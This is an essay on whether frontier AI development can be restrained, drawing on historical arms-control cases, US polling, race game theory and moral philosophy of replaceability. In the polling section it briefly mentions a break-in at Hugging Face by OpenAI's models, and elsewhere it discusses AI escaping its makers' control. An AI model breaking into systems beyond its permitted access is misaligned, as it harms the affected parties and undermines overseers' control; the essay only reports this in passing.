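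Fear of a permanent disadvantage can push governments towards an agreement as well as towards a race. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that if rivals thought the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage through AI, they might develop AI more recklessly to keep up, or even start a preventive war. The paper suggests that the United States could reduce these dangers by credibly holding back, and that its promise to do so might only need to last until the strategic situation changes.

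Rivals are less likely to accept an agreement that preserves the leader's advantage. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union refused. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), researchers have concluded from this that rivals won't regard an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Amodei's plan, which combines a slowdown with tighter chip controls on China, has the same weakness.

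### Many uses and no obvious place to stop

Scharre and Lamberth point out that "no AI" is a much vaguer rule than "no gas". They compare it to a late nineteenth-century promise of "no industrialization". AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues similarly that AI, as a general-purpose technology, is too different from nuclear technology for governments to control its spread in the same way.

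People who argue that AI will be built anyway are right that no modern society has given up a technology as broadly useful as electricity or the internal combustion engine. But hardly anyone proposes giving up all AI. States have tried to restrict particular products of industrial technology, such as exploding bullets and poison gas, and sometimes succeeded. In 1974, biologists paused a few kinds of recombinant DNA experiment and carried on with the rest of biology.

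The dangerous part of frontier AI is harder to single out than it was for the technologies that were given up, because the same model can write a company's software and find flaws in the software that runs a power grid. A ban on one use would leave the model in place, so the serious proposals limit the size of a training run or the abilities of the finished model. Developers increase both gradually, and no particular size or ability is an obvious place to stop.

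Battleships posed the same problem. Navies had been making them steadily bigger, and no particular weight was a natural place to stop. The five main naval powers nevertheless agreed in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to limit each ship to 35,000 tons and to cap the size of each fleet. The limits lasted until Japan left the treaty at the end of 1936. An arbitrary limit can therefore hold for a while if everyone can see who breaks it.

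A limit on training runs would go out of date much faster than a limit on ships, because algorithms keep improving. Peter Barnett also stresses that nobody can yet tell which model will be the first able to cause a catastrophe, and that governments might recognise the point of no return only after passing it. To be safe, they would have to set a low limit, which would also block some harmless models.

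### What a builder can hide

A government can see a nuclear plant going up, but as Korzekwa notes, it may struggle to tell a data centre that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine. Biological weapons raise the same difficulty. An article in War on the Rocks points out that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, often in a factory full of trade secrets. It applies Vaynman and Volpe's theory that states need more monitoring when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike. Without such monitoring, the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme.

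The article places frontier AI between the easy cases and the hard ones, because a cluster of thousands of advanced chips is a large physical object. That reasoning applies to training, but much less to a finished model. Peter Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of only a few chips can run it. The best open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) adds that nuclear weapons have no equivalent of releasing a powerful model to the public.

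Strong encryption is the closest historical match for a released AI model. In the 1990s the United States classified it as a munition and promoted a government back door, but Barnett and colleagues report that these efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. They also report that Catholic monarchies failed to contain the effects of printing, and that smugglers got the designs of British industrial machines out of the country despite an export ban.

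In all three cases, a government wanted to keep using a technology itself while limiting what others did with it. Britain never considered giving up its own machines. The examples are good evidence that governments can't easily contain a technology that already exists and that others want, but they provide little evidence about whether the few organisations able to build something new could agree not to. A government that wants to stop a dangerous model therefore has a much better chance before anyone has trained it.

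### Features that make restraint easier

AI is also easier to restrain in some ways than the technologies that societies gave up. Few developers work at the frontier, and most are in two countries. Scharre and Lamberth think an agreement is easier when it needs fewer parties, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union kept several complicated treaties despite their hostility. Frontier training also depends on a narrow supply of chips and on sites that satellites can photograph. Still, one expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the Cold War treaties were.

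Many of the people building AI say they are afraid of it, which is unusual. CFC manufacturers spent years disputing the evidence against their product, while the heads of several AI companies have asked for a slower pace. Scientists' fears had a great deal of influence on recombinant DNA research, where the scientists controlled the work. But in October 1949, the American government's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb, and President Truman went ahead three months later, largely because he expected the Soviet Union to build one. Investors or governments could similarly overrule frightened AI researchers.

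The danger also falls on the builder. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), starts from the premise that building superintelligence anywhere threatens everyone. Fear of retaliation deters the owners of chemical weapons from using them, but an AI that nobody can control would endanger its builder even without an enemy. This could be the strongest reason to stop, but only for a builder who believes the danger is real.

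### What voters want

Most Americans would prefer that AI develop more slowly. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a September poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% said too slowly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found almost the same share, 63%, in February, so the concern predates both the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and Amodei's call for pacing.

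Rivalry with China seems to matter less to voters than to politicians. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, but slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). When Fox News pollsters asked voters to choose, eight in ten preferred careful development and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

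Support for a halt is less clear. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, just under two-thirds of respondents supported pausing immediately until developers prove AI safe, even though respondents tended to see its development as inevitable. People can easily support a pause when the survey doesn't mention how it would affect their pensions.

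On 3 November 2026, voters in some parts of the United States decided local ballot measures related to data centres. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 41 of these measures. Voters took the restrictive side in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Several Ohio towns banned data centres outright, and others banned those using more than 25 megawatts, a small fraction of what the largest AI sites need.

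Data centers often lost by large margins. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that several Ohio bans passed with 70% of the vote or more, and that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine want to pause construction statewide. Groups backed by the AI industry spent millions on the elections and achieved little. This is some evidence that the industry's money can't always buy political support.

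But these votes were mostly about local concerns rather than the danger of AI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs and local control among the voters' concerns, and others objected to noise and water use. Building a data center somewhere else spares the town the noise but doesn't address anyone's fear of losing control of AI.

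Local opposition could still slow AI if enough places joined in, as it did with nuclear power. Korzekwa warns that such movements are hard to direct. Chernobyl was a good argument for safer reactors, but much of the public concluded that all reactors should be opposed. A movement against data centres might similarly block a hospital's computers along with a dangerous training run, or accept any training run that came with cheap electricity.

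### Which features predict restraint

Setting AI beside five other technologies shows which combination of features is unusual.

| Technology | Value to those who held back | Could others detect cheating? | Number of main producers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Modest, with substitutes | Yes | Few | Worldwide phase-out |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful | No | Few | Most states complied, the Soviet Union cheated |
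| Larger battleships | High | Yes | Five navies | Limits lasted 14 years |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | High | Mostly | Three | Pause lasted almost 3 years |
| Strong encryption | High | No | Many | Controls collapsed within five years |
| Frontier AI | Very high | Large training runs, yes; finished models, no | Few | No agreement so far |

Five hand-picked cases can't establish a rule, but they fit Scharre and Lamberth's broader findings. Restraint lasts longest when the technology given up isn't worth much. When it is worth a lot, restraint can still last some years if there are few producers and they can monitor one another. A slowdown in frontier training would meet both conditions today. A permanent ban would have to last longer than any past restraint on something so valuable.

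The comparison therefore doesn't support the claim that AI cannot be stopped. That claim would need historical cases in which the leading builders feared a technology, could check on one another and still failed to hold back even briefly. It is more accurate to say that AI has not yet been stopped, though the conditions that favour restraint may not last. If better algorithms ever let someone train a dangerous model on a few ordinary chips, controlling AI will be much more like controlling encryption, and it will be close to the truth to say that AI cannot be stopped.

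## How belief in inevitability can bring about the race it predicts

The belief that AI can't be stopped could become true because people act on it, though history doesn't show that it's true. A government that expects its rivals to keep building AI has less reason to hold back, and if it keeps building too, its rivals have less reason to hold back.

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) explains the general pattern with an imaginary bank. In 1932 the bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. They all rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because it can't pay everyone at once. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to behave in a way that makes the belief true. Forecasts of Halley's comet can't be self-fulfilling, because people's beliefs don't affect its orbit.

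Merton also applied the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy to war. In his example, two nations believe that war between them is inevitable, each responds to the other's preparations by making its own, and the growing stockpiles help to cause the war. His definition requires the belief to be false at the start, so it fits an AI race only if the rival would have held back if it had expected the other side to do the same.

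### When belief decides the outcome

Suppose two countries each choose between holding back and racing. The payoffs to us are as follows, and the rival's are the mirror image.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 4 | 0 |
| We race | 3 | 2 |

This is an assurance game, which other writers call a stag hunt, a trust dilemma or a coordination game. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4p to us on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is therefore better only when

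4p > 2 + p, or p > 2/3

If each country is 80% sure that the other will hold back, both hold back and get 4. If a rumour of secret projects cuts their confidence to 60%, both race and get 2, though their preferences haven't changed. Each then sees the other racing and takes this as proof that the rumour was right. The rumour only has to reach one country, because if that country starts to race, the other will see it and follow.

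If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from holding back, whatever the value of p. Each actor does better by racing regardless of what it believes about its rival, so the prediction of a race can't be self-fulfilling. To stop the race, somebody has to change the payoffs, for example with penalties.

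Trust is harder to sustain among several developers. Suppose there are five, and a single one racing is enough to undo the benefit of restraint for the rest. If a developer is 90% sure that each of the other four will hold back, and their choices are independent, it can be only 66% sure that all four will, which is just below the threshold. So the belief that someone will always race can start a race even among companies that mostly trust one another.

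### Which game AI resembles

Katja Grace argued in Time in 2023 that AI differs from a classic arms race, which a country can at least hope to win, because the winner of a race to build AI may be the AI itself. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint, reasoning that someone else might sprint and would be clumsier.

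Grace added that the payoffs for the people racing can differ from those for everyone else. Most of us have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but their investors care a lot. Two companies could therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma even if their countries are in an assurance game.

In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, a philosophy teacher works out where one game turns into the other. Winning the race with an AI that stays under control is worth W, losing to a rival's controlled AI costs W, and losing control of the AI costs both sides D. If nobody builds, everyone gets zero. Let q be the chance that the winner loses control. Building while the rival holds back is then worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when

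q > W/(W + D)

Above that level of risk, the game is an assurance game. The threshold is 10% if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post replied to Hunter Ash, who had argued on social media that the risk would have to be well above 50%. That is roughly right only if losing control is no worse than winning is good.

The post concludes that a deal is feasible by the AI companies' own estimates, since Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. But "feasible" here means only that neither side would cheat if it were sure of the other. Near the switching point, each side has to be very sure indeed. With the post's assumptions, a country should hold back only if p is above (1 − q)W/(qD). When D is nine times W, the threshold is:

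| Chance of losing control | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 11% | 90% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |

Fear of losing the race can't turn the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does make restraint more fragile. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the confidence an actor needs that others will hold back rises from 63% to 77% at a 15% risk.

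A commenter objected that the benefit of winning could be as large as the harm of losing control, because a leader who expects to die of old age might hope that superintelligence would prevent it. The teacher replied that politicians don't currently think this way, though heads of AI companies might. In another version, the loser's AI can also cause a disaster. If the risk is high enough, each side should then hold back regardless of what the other does, so beliefs about the rival again stop mattering.

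Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, use a similar model but assume that one of two countries will certainly build AGI. Each can develop it at a normal pace or accelerate by neglecting safety. The first to build it gets A, the other gets B, and if either accelerates, both pay a shared cost c. A country that goes at the normal pace while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

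(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%, the left side is 20. If the shared cost is 10, both countries accelerate whatever they believe. If the shared cost is 30, they are in an assurance game, and the threshold for going at the normal pace is 20/30, again two thirds.

In a version of the model with many rounds, Abraham and colleagues find that restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, provided careful development brings greater benefits in the meantime. So believing that AGI is about to arrive can also push countries into a race.

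### Whether a winner who takes everything restores the dilemma

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that even the prospect of a huge catastrophe doesn't restrain the racers. In its model, the shared catastrophe doesn't affect either side's decision, so only the prize for coming first matters. David Tan, who wrote the paper, calls the result a "suicide region", in which countries deploy AI that they know to be a bad bet. The region gets wider as the catastrophe gets worse. Smaller disasters wouldn't end the race either, he argues, because the winner would still take everything. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the United States and China as already trapped in this region.

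But Tan models a race that has already started, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. Waiting does little to prevent the catastrophe if a rival is about to deploy anyway, but it could prevent it if the rival might wait too, so the catastrophe then matters to the decision again. Tan's result therefore shows what follows once both sides believe in the race, but it can't show that their belief is correct.

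His result also depends on how much the winner gets. In another article for the Lowy Institute, a sceptic expects Chinese labs to follow closely behind any American superintelligence, and compares this to the United States losing its monopoly on the bomb. Writers for Lawfare add that the contest has no finish line and that knowledge about AI leaks quickly. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, a smaller gap between first and second place makes an assurance game more likely. Tan agrees that sharing the prize would help, and so would holding whoever deploys an unsafe AI liable for the harm.

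Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also doubt that the winner would dominate everyone else. They assign payoffs of 3 to both mutual restraint and racing alone, 1 to mutual racing, and 0 to restraint against a racer, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. However, on these numbers racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival races. Their case for restraint therefore depends on the further benefits of cooperation. They take no position on what to do about a rival who is certain to race whatever others do, because they don't think such a rival exists.

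Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reason for racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to. People want to win because they think superintelligence could defeat a great power's armed forces. But an AI that strong would be deadly if its makers lost control of it, other states would have good reason to attack before it was finished, and whoever controlled it could overthrow their own government. In the paper's example, mutual restraint is worth 10 and no other outcome is worth more than 2. If racing alone is worth 2, mutual racing is worth 1, and holding back while the other side races is worth 0, then each side does better by holding back as long as it sees more than about an 11% chance that the other will too.

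In another, much less encouraging example from the paper, the United States is about to finish building a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, and would wait only if it were more than 90% sure that China would hold back. The two examples aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that countries should try to reach an agreement well before any of them is close to winning.

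So the game depends on how leaders judge the risk as well as on the technology. A president who puts the risk of losing control at 1% could be in a prisoner's dilemma, while one who puts it at 30% is in an assurance game, even if both are racing the same rival. But even in an assurance game, a country can't trust a rival that would rather be the only one racing.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

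In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be able to build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission the year before and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. But in 1942 the German authorities decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb, and in late 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little progress the Germans had made.

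Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left the Manhattan Project at the end of 1944 after he learned that Germany had given up its own bomb project. He later wrote that many colleagues had stayed because they wanted to know whether the bomb would work, or hoped it would end the war with Japan. The work continued, and the United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

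This came closer to being a self-fulfilling prophecy about the Soviet Union than about Germany, since American work on the bomb didn't cause the Germans to build one. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed that they were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. The Soviet Union began a small project, then turned it into a crash programme after Hiroshima. Stalin might well have wanted a bomb eventually anyway, but the American effort gave him a reason to hurry.

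The missile gap is an example of a false belief about a rival's weapons. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence officials thought it could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the danger of falling behind. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped bring the official estimate of Soviet launchers down to between 10 and 25, and the United States was ahead.

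Kennedy's government still ordered hundreds more missiles, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. The Soviet Union built quickly too and passed the American total around 1970. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States had built more than it needed because it couldn't be sure what the Soviets would do. He also said that each side's build-up had driven the other's.

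His account is probably only part of the explanation. Soviet leaders also wanted to avoid another humiliation like the Cuban missile crisis, and they kept adding missiles after the United States stopped increasing its total. In 1979 Harold Brown, a later defence secretary, complained that the Soviets kept building whether America built or cut.

### Talk of a race with China

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the dangers of an AI race from the dangers of talking about one. They worry that such talk could make conflict more likely and encourage developers to cut corners on safety, and they suggest describing AI in ways that encourage collaboration.

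In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh found that neither Chinese rhetoric nor public evidence about investment showed China racing towards AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who cite this finding, argued in July 2025 that nobody else was in a full race either, because governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and many of the best models were open-weight. Their argument is less convincing now that the US government has for nearly three weeks barred foreigners from using Anthropic's best models.

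Some people benefit from talking about a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, collects examples. In 2017, Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests said it would let China take the lead. OpenAI's AI policy suggestions to the Trump administration mentioned China more than 30 times.

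A claim can be true even if the person making it wants a contract, and Transformer accepts that some of those who warn about China are sincere. The article's best evidence that race talk does harm comes from Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America. She was in Shanghai in 2025 when the US government published an AI plan, which it opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. A self-fulfilling prophecy would start this way, but this is only one person's account.

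Talk of a race can also help to prevent one. Merton used the term "suicidal prophecies" for predictions that don't come true because they lead people to change course. A warning that a race would end in disaster could work this way if leaders respond by negotiating.

Surveys give only indirect evidence about how talk of an AI race affects the public. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China. People who saw AI as risky were more willing to support its military use, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Perhaps frightened people want their own side armed, but the survey didn't test whether fear of a rival was the reason.

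American polls suggest the opposite. Most people favoured caution even in the Future of Life Institute's survey, where respondents tended to see AI as inevitable, so people can believe in inevitability and still want restraint. None of these surveys compared people who had just heard about a race with similar people who hadn't, which would be the obvious way to measure the effect of hearing about one. The beliefs of a few executives and officials probably matter more than those of voters.

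### If the rival really is racing

People who believe in a race may be right. If China would race to build superintelligence whatever the United States did, the belief would have been true from the start, so it wouldn't be a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense. American racing could still make China go faster, so the belief could be true and also reinforce itself.

Failing to believe in a real race can be the worse mistake. In the first table, a country loses 2 by holding back while its rival races, but only 1 by racing against a rival that would have held back, so it needs to be more than 50% sure that the rival will hold back before it does the same. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build an atomic bomb, but it took four. The United States also wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders would keep their promise to give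 up biological weapons.

It is hard to tell afterwards whether a race was real from the beginning because, as Merton pointed out, a false prophet will cite what happened as proof. Merton tested such beliefs by looking at what happened when people stopped acting on them. White American trade unionists had excluded black workers, saying that they broke strikes. Many black workers broke strikes because the unions had shut them out of other jobs. In industries where unions let them in, black strikebreakers virtually disappeared.

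A country could test its belief about a rival in the same way, by slowing down for a period whose risks it can accept and seeing what the rival does. Merton doubted that information campaigns alone would work, since people rarely drop a deep-rooted false belief just because someone tells them the truth.

Inspections can also raise confidence, and Katzke and Futerman argue that they needn't be perfect. Suppose a government with the payoffs in the first table is 50% sure that its rival is holding back, so it races. The rival then agrees to an inspection that an honest country passes 90% of the time and a cheat passes 30% of the time. If the rival passes, the government should be 75% sure that the rival is holding back, which is enough for the government to hold back too. If the rival fails, the government should be only 12.5% sure. A fairly poor inspection can therefore stop a race between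 two countries that would both prefer restraint. If one of them would rather race even when it trusts the other, inspectors could catch it cheating, but penalties would also be needed to make it hold back.

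## Whether being replaceable excuses the builder

Someone could accept that stopping would not improve safety, or would even add danger because a keener rival would take over, and still think it wrong to build AI. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, mostly with examples about weapons, pollution and food.

### Beans and votes

Jonathan Glover discusses this excuse in a 1975 paper, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), lecture notes on the paper, gives the example of someone who wishes nobody worked on chemical weapons but thinks turning down a job in a weapons laboratory would achieve nothing, since somebody else would take it. Glover defends a consequentialist view, on which only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong, so he accepts that an act isn't wrong if it truly makes no difference. But he thinks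 people are often mistaken when they say their own acts make no difference.

In Glover's best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred villagers each have a plate of a hundred baked beans. In the first raid, each bandit eats one villager's lunch. In the next, each bandit takes one bean from every plate. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (Glover, quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013). The villagers are as hungry as they were after the first raid. Glover concludes that each bandit has still done a hundredth of the harm, or one whole lunch.

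He contrasts harms like this one, which add up even when each part is too small to notice, with cases that have a sharp threshold. In an election, once a candidate has a majority, further votes for that candidate do not affect the result.

Whether being replaceable excuses the builder of a dangerous technology depends on how the danger arises. If each builder's product adds its own danger, a builder is like one bandit in a gang and can't excuse its share by pointing to the others. If the first builder to finish takes a single gamble for everybody, a fifth builder is more like a voter whose candidate already has enough votes to win, and the excuse has to be taken seriously.

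Glover warns against what he calls a size illusion. A donor may think a gift to famine relief is pointless because the famine will continue, even though the gift saves somebody's life. A company might make the same mistake if it saw no point in stopping because that would lower the chance of human extinction only slightly.

Glover also discusses whether the principle could be true but dangerous to teach, because people would use bad arguments about what would have happened anyway to rationalise terrible behaviour. A company with billions of dollars at stake is clearly at risk of doing this.

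### George the chemist

Bernard Williams, in "A Critique of Utilitarianism", describes a chemist called George who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the work will go ahead anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a chemist with no such scruples, who will pursue the research with more zeal.

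This is the strong form of the argument about rivals, in which holding back does harm. If George counts only outcomes, he should take the job, since his family will be better off and the weapons will be developed more slowly. Williams doubts that George should take it, because he thinks counting only outcomes ignores the difference between what George does and what other people do. George would then be as responsible for the work his rival would do as for his own.

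Williams also thinks that people live by particular projects and commitments. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) illustrates this with a father who looks after his own son, though other children need help more. George's opposition to chemical weapons is such a commitment. If he has to drop it whenever somebody else's plans change which choice has the best consequences, it is hard to see how he ever held it. Williams says George would lose his integrity by dropping it.

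A utilitarian could try to count George's misery in the job as a further consequence of taking it. Williams replies persuasively that if taking the job really is right, George's misery is a mistake he ought to get over, so it can't be much of a reason for refusing.

The obvious objection is that George puts his own integrity above the lives of the people the keener chemist's weapons will kill. Glover suspected that refusals like this can come from possessiveness about one's own virtue. The objection gets stronger as the stakes rise. In Williams's companion case, a captain will shoot twenty villagers unless a traveller called Jim shoots one of them. Williams allows that Jim may have to do it, but objects to treating the answer as obvious. So integrity is probably best understood as one reason among others, which a large enough difference in outcomes can outweigh. There is only weak evidence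 that whoever would replace a leading AI company would be any worse, so a reason like George's still has considerable force for these companies.

But George's reason applies only to people who think nobody should do the work. Amodei doesn't think that, because he believes people can build AI safely. If he changed his mind, he might stop for George's reason, even though a rival would carry on. Joseph Rotblat was closer to George's position when he left the Manhattan Project, which finished the bomb without him.

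MacAskill (2014) argues that the difference a person would make by taking a job is often the dominant moral consideration in choosing a career, and that every moral theory should give it some weight. But Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, shows that comparing yourself with your replacement is too simple. The person you displace takes another job, which displaces somebody else, and so on. If George takes the post, his zealous rival may well go to a different weapons laboratory.

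The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had promoted the idea of replaceability, but played it down in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). It advised readers to do a much more detailed analysis before concluding that they would have little impact, and noted that people who suit a job well are probably not especially replaceable. Supporters of SURA, who want worried employees to leave AI companies, could use this point, because the most talented researchers have the weakest grounds for saying that someone else would do their work just as well.

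### A small chance of a large effect

People who say they make no difference usually know only that they probably make none. Shelly Kagan bases a consequentialist reply on this in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). In his example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases don't change how many chickens suffer on factory farms. But a customer who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 chickens, so the expected harm is the same as if every purchase made one more chicken suffer.

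Kagan thinks that harms too small to notice work in the same way. He imagines a torture machine with a thousand switches, each adding a tiny amount of current. With no switches on, the victim says he is in no pain, and with all of them on he is in agony. If no single switch changed his answer, he would still say "no pain" after the thousandth. At least one switch must therefore change his answer, and anyone who flips a switch risks flipping one that does.

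For a builder, this means that the probability that somebody else will build it reduces the expected harm but doesn't excuse it, which is how the formula for G treats R. But Kagan accepts a limit to the reply. Suppose a reliable source proves to you that the butcher will sell exactly 66 other chickens today. Yours would be the 67th, far from the number that triggers a new crate, and Kagan says that a consequentialist then has no objection to your buying it, unless it encourages others. By the same reasoning, a builder who knew for certain that an identical rival would immediately replace it would do nothing wrong by building.

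Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that people are often much closer to this position than Kagan assumes. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. One more sale could therefore lead him to print 5,000 more shirts, but it would need at least a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering that increase to add at least one shirt on average. Given Richard's sales history, the chance is far lower. Budolfson thinks real supply chains have enough slack to absorb a single customer's choice in much the same way.

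Extra builders also make it less likely that one builder's stopping will prevent the danger. Suppose there are five, and any one of them is enough to bring it about. One builder's stopping prevents the danger only if the other four also stop. If each of those four has an independent 10% chance of stopping, the chance that all four stop is one in 10,000, far below one in five.

Even that chance matters when extinction is at stake. If the technology carries a 20% risk of killing eight billion people, a 1 in 10,000 chance of keeping it from being built is worth 160,000 expected lives. A slightly more careless replacement could easily cancel out that benefit. But the four decisions are unlikely to be independent, since one frightening accident could persuade everyone at once, and that would make the chance much higher.

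The philosopher Richard Chappell, in *When is Inefficacy Objectionable?* (2020), thinks the real difficulty for consequentialists arises when each person is right to carry on although all of them together ought to stop. Slack alone doesn't create this difficulty. If you can't secure a good outcome, a theory that tells you not to try is correct. And if there is so much slack that all the likely new vegetarians together couldn't use it up, they have no more reason to give up meat as a group than each has alone. But five builders could each be right to carry on although all five ought to stop, because if they all stopped there would be no slack left.

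### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky (2016) says in *The Problem of Collective Impact* that some acts have no chance of making a difference, so Kagan's reply can't cover every case. But she denies that an act has to make a difference to help.

Nefsky uses an example of Derek Parfit's. Ten thousand men are suffering from thirst in a desert, and ten thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart for them. Each pint gives each man one extra drop, which he won't feel. Nefsky thinks that adding a pint can still be real progress towards relieving the men's thirst, and many voters think of their own vote in much the same way. On her account, the duty is to help often enough, rather than on every possible occasion. In *What is the point of helping?*, James Fanciullo objects that her account gives the wrong results in some cases, and that we may therefore have no reason to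 help in any.

Even if Nefsky is right, her account doesn't settle what a replaceable builder should do. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) describes a second version of the desert case, in which a perfectly reliable machine will fill the cart whatever anyone pours in, so the outcome no longer depends on what people do, as it did in the first version. She treats George's case as a separate problem because the harm in it is inevitable.

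A company that says its rivals will build AI anyway is treating their behavior as fixed. But its rivals are run by people who are still deciding, and some have said they would stop if the others did. Even if one company can't change the outcome alone, all of them together might.

Nefsky also objects to the view that people should act mainly to express their concern. If that were the point of giving water, you could hold up a banner instead and keep your pint. Likewise, an AI company could sign a statement in favour of slowing down and go on building. To argue that it should stop building, a critic needs a reason connected to the harm itself or, like George's, to taking part in the work.

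### When everybody has the excuse

If each of five builders is replaceable by the other four, each can truthfully say that its own decision changed nothing. If all five build and a disaster results, then by this reasoning none of them did anything wrong.

In Parfit's simplest version, two men shoot the same victim at the same moment, when either shot would have killed him. Neither man made him worse off. In 1984 Parfit argued that each acted wrongly because of what they did together. He took this back in *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft (Parfit 1988). There he argued that, judged by the actual consequences, the two act wrongly together, because together they could have spared the victim, but neither acts wrongly individually. He saw no contradiction, since people who are each weak can be strong together.

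For Parfit, blame depends instead on what each man intended and had reason to believe. If neither knew about the other, both attempted murder, and each deserves as much blame as a successful murderer, since wrongdoers don't split a fixed amount of blame. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each did wrong by agreeing, because the death wasn't yet certain and each man's promise made the other more likely to shoot.

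A company can't use its rivals' present strength to excuse the earlier choices that helped create that strength. It may be replaceable today partly because it spent years training staff, attracting investors and showing that the product would sell. When it made those choices, the rivals it now points to may not have existed, or may not have been interested in AI.

Parfit pictures the possible outcomes as a landscape in which higher ground is better. If a builder who stops alone makes things neither better nor worse, the builders are in a flat valley. Stopping can't do any harm, and it does a great deal of good if the others stop too, so even the slightest chance that they will is reason enough to stop. The claim that stopping alone makes no difference, taken literally, is therefore an argument for stopping. A builder can answer that stopping would cost it a fortune, but that answer is a defense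 of its profits.

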